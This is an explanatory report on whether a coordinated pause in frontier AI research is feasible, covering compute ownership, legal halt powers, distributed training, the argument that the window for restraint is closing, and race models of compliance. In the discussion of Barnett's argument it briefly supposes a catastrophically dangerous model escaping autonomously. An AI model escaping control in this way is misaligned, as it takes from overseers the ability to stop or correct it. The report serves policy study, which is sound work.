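# How the location and organisation of frontier AI research affect whether a coordinated pause is possible

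## What a coordinated pause is and how frontier research can be organised

In a coordinated pause in artificial intelligence (AI), several developers together halt specified development work under shared conditions. The developers that matter most are frontier projects, the organisations or parts of organisations that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement says that the world lacks these tools today. How hard they would be to build depends partly on who runs the research and where. A handful of rival companies, a loose network of university laboratories and a government programme on a secured site would each stop work in a different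 way and need a different kind of inspection.

### Training, inference, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and it can have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights, for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in shorter rounds of post-training. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, whether for a paying customer or for the developer's own engineers. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

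Compute is the processing capacity behind all of this, mostly specialised chips in data centres. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a developer's compute into three shares, *i* for serving customers, *x* for research that makes models more capable and *s* for safety research, so that

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

In Gan's model, capability *F* grows at the rate φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^ε, where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share used for capability research, and φ(*F*) measures how much existing models speed up that research. Gan sets ε at one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and a twentieth to safety. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the notation makes it easier to define a pause.

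### Pause, pacing, delayed release and ban

A pause stops the work it covers, but the chips can stay in use. Under the halt that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers, companies would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models. Safety research can also continue, if someone can distinguish it from capabilities research.

Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping all development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes several options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A gentler option reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for making models better. Another lets companies automate their research only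 with models at least nine months old. Both Gan and AI Futures Project count a pause as one kind of pacing. The narrower usage, in which pacing always leaves some capability work running, is worth keeping because inspectors of a paced programme have to measure how much frontier training there is and what it is for, rather than just check whether there is any. AI Futures Project concedes that even during a pause, companies could stockpile training data and their engineers would go on making inference cheaper.

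A cap on training compute is a form of pacing, not a pause. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap, even one set below the amount of compute developers commonly use.

A delay in release is weaker still, because the developer has already trained the model and its staff may be using it to build the next one. AI Futures Project's pause therefore explicitly covers internal models.

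A permanent ban is at the other end of the range and has no restart. Finke notes that some writers want certain levels of capability never to exist, and an agreement based on that view would need no condition for relaxing it. Most serious proposals are conditional. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could be a very long time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a moratorium of years or longer. They also distinguish the halt itself from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt on demand, which someone could support without wanting a halt now.

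Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Any pause has to specify what must stop, and that specification becomes outdated over time.

### Five tests of feasibility

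A coordinated pause is feasible only if it meets five requirements: the parties can agree to it, each can stop its own work, others can check that it has stopped, the pause can survive leaks and defection, and work can restart on known conditions. A given way of organising research can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another.

Agreement is hard because, in Gan's model, both countries benefit if both restrain themselves, but a country that does so alone leaves itself exposed, and each is still tempted to advance in secret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises a more basic doubt about whether the world still has the political capacity to stop.

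A coordinated pause requires someone in each organisation who can give the order to stop, and staff, contractors and automated systems that will carry it out. The order may have to extend beyond the training cluster. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between the power to restrict training, post-training and inference. They observe that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late and the authorities have to restrict inference. For a company, that means shutting down the part of the business that brings in revenue.

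Checking that developers are observing a pause relies heavily on monitoring compute, which is bulky and expensive. Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of the available methods in 2025. They found no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they rated location tracking built into the chips "low", a grade for methods without functional prototypes. Whether companies and governments would let inspectors in depends a good deal on who owns the data centre.

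A pause can fail through a leak, when copied weights or published methods give outsiders the work that the signatories have stopped, or through defection, when a signatory resumes it. The measure for defection is breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the pause needs to gain a decisive or dangerous advance. Breakout time can shrink even if every party complies. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it defected on the first day of the pause, but under six months if it defected in month 24, because both sides would have kept adding chips. The 12-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's judgement of how long China would need if the United States stopped, so the two sources do not independently support it, but breakout time would also shrink from a different starting figure.

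How development restarts after a pause gets the least attention. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but developers who expect it to hold can spend the last months preparing to resume at full speed. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded when the pause begins, specifies when development can safely resume.

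### Four ways to organise the work

Three questions sort the possible arrangements: who funds the work, who commands it, and who can see it.

| Structure | Who funds it | Who commands it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Each company's investors, lenders and customers | Each company's own managers and board | Its staff, plus outsiders it admits or the law lets in |
| National champion | Private investors and the state, in varying mixture | Its managers, under strong state influence or direction | The company and the state behind it |
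| Federated network | Common funders, often public | Each laboratory's own director | Other members, through publication and shared standards |
| Single centralised project | One state, an alliance or a pooled fund | One chain of command | Those whom the project clears, and its overseers |

In the United States in 2026, frontier AI research is done mainly by competing companies, with no single body directing them all. This would remain true even if a regulator gained the power to halt them all, because the companies' boards would still make every other decision.

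A national champion is a company or laboratory that a state backs as its leading project and can strongly influence or direct. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) lists state aid, encouragement of domestic mergers and opposition to foreign takeovers among the ways states back their champions. None of these lets a minister order a research team to stop work, so a state's ability to direct its champion matters more for a pause than the support it provides.

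Federated networks consist of separately governed laboratories linked by common funders, standards or publication. In experimental particle physics, for example, overlapping experiments connect 9 US Department of Energy laboratories with 124 universities and colleges, according to *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026). European researchers have proposed something similar for AI. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes two open letters, one for a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems and one for a confederation of AI laboratories, alongside Gary Marcus's call for a "CERN for AI" modelled on the particle-physics centre near Geneva. The obstacle to frontier research in such networks is money. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judges that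 no academic group could raise the investment that frontier training will need, which he projects will reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Evidence about how federated networks stop research therefore has to come mostly from other sciences.

A single centralised project puts all the frontier work of a country, an alliance or the world under one chain of command. A government could create one without buying anyone out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a state that monopolises the necessary compute and so in effect bans frontier training elsewhere. Teams inside a single project may still race each other, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes, but somebody has the authority to make them stop.

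### Hard cases

Real organisations don't fit neatly into these categories, but we can usually classify them by who commands them. For example, a state can threaten to stop buying from a private company that depends on state contracts. Early in 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed publicly over military use of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* starts from this dispute. A ministry with firm command over a company would have little need for such a dispute. If the state can cancel a contract but cannot order a training run to end, the company belongs with the competing companies, however much of its income comes from the state.

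The reverse case is a state laboratory that a contractor runs. At Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, a private contractor employs the staff, but the US government owns the site, pays for the work and sets the mission, so the laboratory is still part of a centralised project. The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield offers as a model for an allied AI project, is similarly mixed. The US government leads it, allied states share the cost, and Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft.

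The label "national champion" is a poor guide to how frontier research is organised. The Trump administration plans to give it to more than two dozen AI companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*), but they would still compete with one another. Mistral is called a "French champion", yet *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that the South Korean firm Samsung led its latest funding round, worth €3 billion.

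Government shareholdings are better evidence of control, though not conclusive. The US government holds stakes in 40 companies across the economy, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, interprets them as attempts to gain control. The stakes may or may not lead to control. A comment under *Soft nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to steer AI laboratories, notes that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it.

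### Organisation is not geography

Where research happens is a separate question from who controls it. A single company can employ researchers in London and California, train models in Texas and keep copies of its weights in several countries. Competing companies can also operate close together, as in Northern Virginia, which has the densest concentration of data centres in the world and where rival cloud companies run them within a few miles of one another.

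The organisation of frontier research determines whose order to pause the staff will follow, while its location determines whose courts can enforce that order, whose inspectors can enter the sites, and which power company can cut the supply. Gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, one of the measures that Barnett and colleagues list, would simplify inspection without merging any companies. Merging all the companies could still leave the chips as scattered as before.

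### Two fields for comparison

Frontier AI research has rarely stopped, so much of the evidence about pauses has to come from older kinds of dangerous research. High-containment biological laboratories use airlocks and filtered air to contain pathogens that can cause severe or fatal disease. At biosafety level 4, the highest level, staff work in pressure suits or at sealed cabinets. These laboratories belong to universities, health agencies, armed forces and some companies. Within a country they often have the same funders and rules but no common director, which makes them the closest example of a federated network doing hazardous work. They also have experience with stand-downs, in which work is suspended by order and then restarted in stages. They differ from AI companies partly in how easily their dangerous materials can be copied and used. Although a virus multiplies and its genetic sequence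 can be sent like any other file, turning either into a usable stock takes skill and equipment, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights is ready to run on suitable chips. Laboratories also face less commercial pressure, since closing one means lost grant money and months of delay to someone's career, while an AI company that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival.

Nuclear weapons complexes are the laboratories, factories and test sites where states design, build and maintain warheads. They are the fullest example of centralised dangerous research, with decades of experience in secrecy, stand-downs and arms control between enemies. The American complex also has internal competition, since Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design warheads. But stealing plutonium or enriched uranium leaves a measurable shortfall in the stock, while a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave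 the original in place. Warheads also have no paying customers, whereas the chips that train a frontier model can be switched to commercial work within hours. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, accept that there is no perfect precedent, because the technologies that states have restricted often promised modest short-term benefits, and AI hardware has so many ordinary uses that an inspector may struggle to identify the dangerous ones. The supply of AI chips, however, may be easier to control because fewer companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls, against one to three companies at many steps in making advanced AI chips.

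## Where frontier AI research is done and who can order it to stop

A frontier project has four kinds of location, and different authorities have power over each. Its researchers work in one or two cities, its chips run in data centres that may be on another continent, copies of its weights are stored wherever the model is served to customers, and its owner has its legal seat in the country whose courts and company law bind its directors.

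| Developer | Researchers | Chips | Weights | Owner's legal seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly San Francisco, some in London and Zurich | Rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI | Its rented machines and cloud companies' services | United States |
| OpenAI | Mainly San Francisco, some in London | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Its rented machines and cloud companies' services; some smaller models are public | United States |
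| Google DeepMind | London and California | Google's own | Google's data centres; the smaller Gemma models are public | United States |
| SpaceXAI | Mainly California | Its own, mostly in Tennessee | Its own servers; some older Grok models are public | United States |
| Meta | Mainly California | Its own, plus rented capacity | Its own servers; the older Llama models are public | United States |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Mainly Hangzhou and Beijing | Mostly in China, some rented abroad | Many models are public | China, though Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company |

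The weights are the hardest of the four to locate. Developers do not disclose where they keep their copies. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the big cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, so working copies are in several companies' data centres. Once a developer has put its weights online, as Chinese developers often do, no government can recall them.

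### Who has the chips

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves under a fifth for the rest of the world. The American share is still rising. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same research. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world's total, but many of its chips are less powerful.

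The compute gap between the United States and China is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

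Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Governments hold little of it directly, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share held by governments and academia had shrunk. A state that wants to stop a large training run will therefore nearly always have to act through a company.

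The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates each developer's capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about five million, but its cloud customers and its advertising and search systems used much of that, and Google DeepMind's share may have been a little under half. Meta's use is harder to estimate. These estimates are tentative, but together the five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute then in operation.

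An order that stopped all five would therefore leave more than half of the world's AI chips running, and another developer could rent them. The leading companies' share may grow, however. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total was tripling. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic both kept outpacing the total by that much, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. A halt that covered only the leading companies would then cover most of the chips.

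### One project in several jurisdictions

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. Others work in California, and Google's American parent, Alphabet, owns the whole organisation. Epoch AI's table of large data centres lists 17 Google sites that were running or under construction in mid-2026, all in the United States.

| Who acts | What would stop | What could continue |
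|---|---|---|
| Google's management | Training, internal use, customer service and paid research, in every country | Public Gemma models on other people's machines |
| London researchers, by refusing to work | Projects that depend on them | Jobs already running, and their colleagues' work in California |
| UK government | Work in the London offices | Training in American data centres |
| US government, if it had the legal power | The data centres, the parent company and, through the parent, the London staff | Public Gemma models |
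| European Commission | Supply of Gemini models in the EU | Training and internal use |
| A local electricity company | One site | The other sites |

Only Google's own management can stop all of its frontier AI research at short notice. The British government has authority over many of the researchers but none of the large computers they use. It could stop some of Google's best researchers from working for a time, but their colleagues in California could take over the training runs, and Google could offer the London staff a transfer. British ministers who wanted to end a training run would mostly have to persuade Google's management or the US government.

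### Leverage outside the developer

Among outsiders, cloud companies can act fastest. They can suspend a customer's account or disconnect a cluster within hours if their own engineers cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to this because they rent nearly all their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI could in theory cut off Anthropic's access, but it would lose the rent and probably face a lawsuit. Anthropic could also move its most important jobs to Amazon's and Google's chips, so at least three companies would have to act together to stop it this way. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of their chips, so no cloud company could stop them in this way.

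An electricity supplier can cut off a site in minutes, unless the operator has its own turbines or generators. This is a crude way to stop research, because customers lose the service too. It may not end the training run either, since developers regularly save checkpoints (copies of the half-trained weights) and can resume from the last one at another site. Officials who grant permits and grid connections cannot act quickly, but they can keep the next site from opening. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition among the limits on American data centres.

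Chip designers and chip makers control growth. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on new compute this year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If that rate held, the total stock would grow at about the same pace, and a one-year stop in deliveries would leave the world with

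1 / 2.5 = 40%

of the compute it would otherwise have had. That is a large effect, but developers would keep every chip they had on the day deliveries stopped, and those chips have already trained today's frontier models.

Such a stop would also not bind China's own chip industry, though that industry is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main shortage. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

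In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) try to combine these separate points of leverage into one system. They propose technical, tracing and legal controls, and argue that a pause would collapse if any one were missing. The technical controls are chips that cannot exceed a set amount of computation, that need a fresh licence to keep working, that connect only to a fixed set of other chips, or that run only approved models. Tracing would use a global register of chips, records of each change of hands and identity checks on buyers. The legal controls are export controls and production quotas. Each control needs someone to write the rule, someone to block or punish violations, and someone to check afterwards, much as a state writes a tax code, withholds tax from wages and audits returns.

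They concede that some of the hardware controls are not ready for use. Even once they are ready, older chips will lack them. At the growth rate above, after a year of selling only modified chips, about 60% of the world's compute would have the controls, and the other 40% would still be enough for very large training runs. Modified chips would therefore have to go on sale well before a pause is needed.

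None of these outsiders can stop algorithmic research, the search for ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. It needs some chips for experiments, but much of it is thinking and writing code. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A task that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100 in a little over six years at the low rate, or in about 20 months at the high rate. The outsiders also cannot control copied weights, because the largest public models are about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

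### Legal powers to order a halt

No US federal statute lets an official stop a domestic training run because the model might be dangerous. Emergency economic powers let the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, so they are poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not authorise anyone to order a developer to stop. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill of September 2025, has not become law. It would go further by forbidding companies to deploy an advanced system outside a federal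 evaluation programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

The US government has much stronger powers over foreign projects. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Earlier controls depended on where the chips went, so a Chinese developer could avoid them by renting American chips in a third country. The new rule depends instead on where the customer or its parent company is based. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced it only four days before it took effect.

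Enforcement has been slower. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the department stalled for months on blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and acted only after press leaks. In Rhodium's model, strict enforcement of all the controls would raise the American lead in compute over Chinese firms in 2027 from six times to twelve. The US government has also loosened the controls. In January it began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow sales of up to a million chips. A coordinated pause that relied on export controls would depend on whether the officials who prevailed in Washington at the time favoured strict controls.

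China's published rules deal mainly with services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, but the measures exempt research that the developer does not offer to the public. Beijing could probably do more than the published rules provide for. When Nvidia's H200 chip became available, Chinese customs officials initially blocked it, according to reports that TIME cites. They did not need an AI statute to do so. It is unclear whether an informal instruction could stop a secret training run as effectively as it could stop a shipment, because there is no known case of one being used that way.

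The European Union has the most explicit legal power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can revise this threshold without taking a new law through the full Parliament. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have a weak case for stopping a training run, especially one outside the EU.

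The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or unwind takeovers of AI companies, but only those completed since November 2020, so it does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. In a grave emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act to prohibit specified activities for 30 days at a time. Nobody has tried to use that Act on software research, and a court might doubt that a model still in training meets its definition of an emergency.

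Most of the commitments developers have made about stopping are voluntary. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the firms that agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies set themselves. No outside body can order a signatory to comply.

### Training across distant sites

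Every power tied to territory depends on a large training run being in a specific place. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process different data, then combine their corrections to the weights after every step, which may take only seconds. This needs very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together.

Distributed training loosens that requirement. In one common method, each site *i* starts from the same weights *θ*, trains alone for several hundred steps and arrives at its own version *θᵢ*. The *n* sites then share only their changes, and the new common weights are

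*θ*′ = *θ* + *η* · (1/*n*) Σ(*θᵢ* − *θ*),

where *η* sets how far to move in the average direction. Then the cycle repeats. Suppose that the weights are one terabyte, each step takes ten seconds, and the sites have connections of ten gigabits per second. Sending the weights once takes about 800 seconds. If the sites did this after every step, the chips would be idle 99% of the time. If they did it every 500 steps, the figure would be about 14%, and engineers can reduce it further by compressing the data or sending it while training continues.

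The largest multi-site training projects link a few enormous sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres in 2023. Microsoft has since built a private network between its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so that one job can use both. Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity for mid-2026 at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, but the sizes of the jobs run across both sites are not public. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes a state-backed Chinese network that joins computing centres in 40 cities, and repeats the operators' claim that it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site. Nobody could hide projects like these, but they complicate jurisdiction, since Georgia could shut down its half of a run while the Wisconsin half continued.

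Runs over the ordinary internet would be harder to find, and they are far smaller. One of the largest with public documentation is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that scattered participants trained in 2026 on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard approximation, six operations per weight per token, gives

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations,

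about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, which frontier models passed years ago. Scaling this up in secret would be laborious. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require registration of any cluster stronger than 16 H100s. Someone who wanted to hide 100,000 chips below that limit would need 6,250 separate clusters, all exchanging terabytes with one another. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic, and admits that a competent adversary might evade the second. For now, distributed training does more to divide authority over a run than to conceal it.

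### The argument that the window is closing

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours a halt, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. Under the regime Barnett wants to keep possible, governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that undermines the threshold. Barnett lists 15 ways to lose this option and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need much less compute, and the development, release or autonomous escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

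Barnett's argument rests mostly on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Until a dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on a limited number of large clusters. Once one exists, they have to watch small clusters too, and the developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. Since nobody knows in advance when that point will come, Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and preparing inspections now.

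AI hardware is becoming more concentrated by share, as the figures for the United States and the five big owners show, but absolute numbers support Barnett's premise that it is spreading out of reach. Barnett relies on those numbers and grants that most chips are in American data centres. If world supply grew 2.5 times in a year while the share going outside the United States fell from 28% to 22%, the amount going abroad would still almost double. Smuggling adds to that amount. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used two methods, one based on reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on evidence of resale inside China, and the results largely overlapped. Even the low figure would be enough for a frontier training run. But chips hidden from the US government may still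 be visible to the Chinese government, which would have its own reasons to find them if China had joined a pause.

Barnett also relies on the claim that the vast majority of compute is in relatively few large data centres, which would make it easy to track. The evidence for this is weaker. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China, accounts for only about 27% of the compute in use worldwide. The list is incomplete, and much of the remaining compute may be in other large buildings that inspectors would first have to find.

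The definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is the most doubtful part. It covers systems that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. AI companies already use their models to write code and speed up research, so on a strict reading some current models may qualify, although Barnett treats existing models as outside the definition. If some do qualify, it is already too late for the less demanding option of controlling only training. On a looser reading there is still time, but the threshold is then a matter of judgement, and governments would probably disagree about it.

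How much of this matters depends on the length of the pause. Barnett wants assurance strong enough for years of restraint and accepts that research restrictions become necessary if a halt lasts more than a few months. Over three months, algorithmic progress at the rates Barnett cites would cut the compute needed for a given capability by between about a quarter and nearly two thirds. A short pause among the few companies that now lead could survive the smaller cut and perhaps the larger one. Over five years, even the lowest rate would reduce the compute needed more than two hundredfold, and knowing where today's large data centres are would give governments much less control.

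## Whether fewer projects make a pause easier to agree

A short pause would need only the few projects at the frontier to take part, so merging some of them might seem to make one easier still. The argument has four premises:

- A project that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.
- It will therefore stop only if it expects them to stop too.
- Every additional rival is one more party that may refuse, or agree and then cheat.
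- Merging projects removes rivals without making those that remain keener to race.

If all four are true, two frontier projects should find it easier to agree on a pause than ten would.

Experience supports the premise that laboratories fear stopping alone. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological threats to human survival, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it thought that stopping alone would merely let another developer take the lead. The premises about the number of projects and about mergers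 are less certain.

### Counting possible defectors

If *n* projects each independently keep to a pause with probability *p*, the chance that all of them comply is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.9, that chance is 0.90 for one project, 0.59 for five and 0.12 for twenty. The 0.9 is only an illustration, but for any *p* below 1 the chance falls as the number of projects grows. Twenty independent projects would each have to be about 99.5% likely to comply for there to be a 90% chance that all of them do.

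This calculation's weak point is that it assumes each company decides independently. AI companies watch one another closely, and an executive deciding whether to keep a promise will want to know whether competitors are keeping theirs. American companies also answer to the same federal government, so a regulator that worries one of them will probably worry the rest. Companies also react to the same events, since after a serious accident at one, politicians, customers and employees put the same questions to all of them.

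Suppose circumstances favour restraint four times out of five, and each project complies with probability 0.99 in favourable circumstances and 0.54 otherwise. Each project's average probability of complying is still 0.9, but as the number of projects grows, the chance that all of them comply falls much more slowly than it would if their decisions were independent.

| Number of projects | All comply, deciding independently | All comply, sharing circumstances |
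|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Dependence between the companies' decisions can also make a pause less likely to hold. Once four companies have stopped, the fifth has more to gain by carrying on, since it would have the frontier to itself. If that temptation outweighed the tendency to imitate, the chance that all five comply could be as low as 0.5, even though each is still 90% reliable on average. Imitation is more likely to be the stronger influence if the companies can see each other stop.

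A pause may not need full compliance. If five independent projects could tolerate one defection, their pause would have a 92% chance of holding. Whether they could tolerate it depends on who defects. A company that is far behind or short of chips could train for months without endangering the agreement, so what matters is how many projects have a short breakout time. That number is probably much smaller than the number of companies that train large models.

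A merged project may also be less than 90% likely to comply. On the shared-circumstances figures, merging five companies into one improves the odds of a pause only if the new project is more than 77% likely to comply, which depends on what its owners created it to do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument for having fewer projects. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

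A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is 1, abandoning every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When *µ* is 5, it helps only a fifth as much as that increase in skill.

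The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

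*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

The other two cases give the teams more information. If each knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

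again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, and a narrow lead is therefore dangerous. Putting *e* = 0.5 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
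|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

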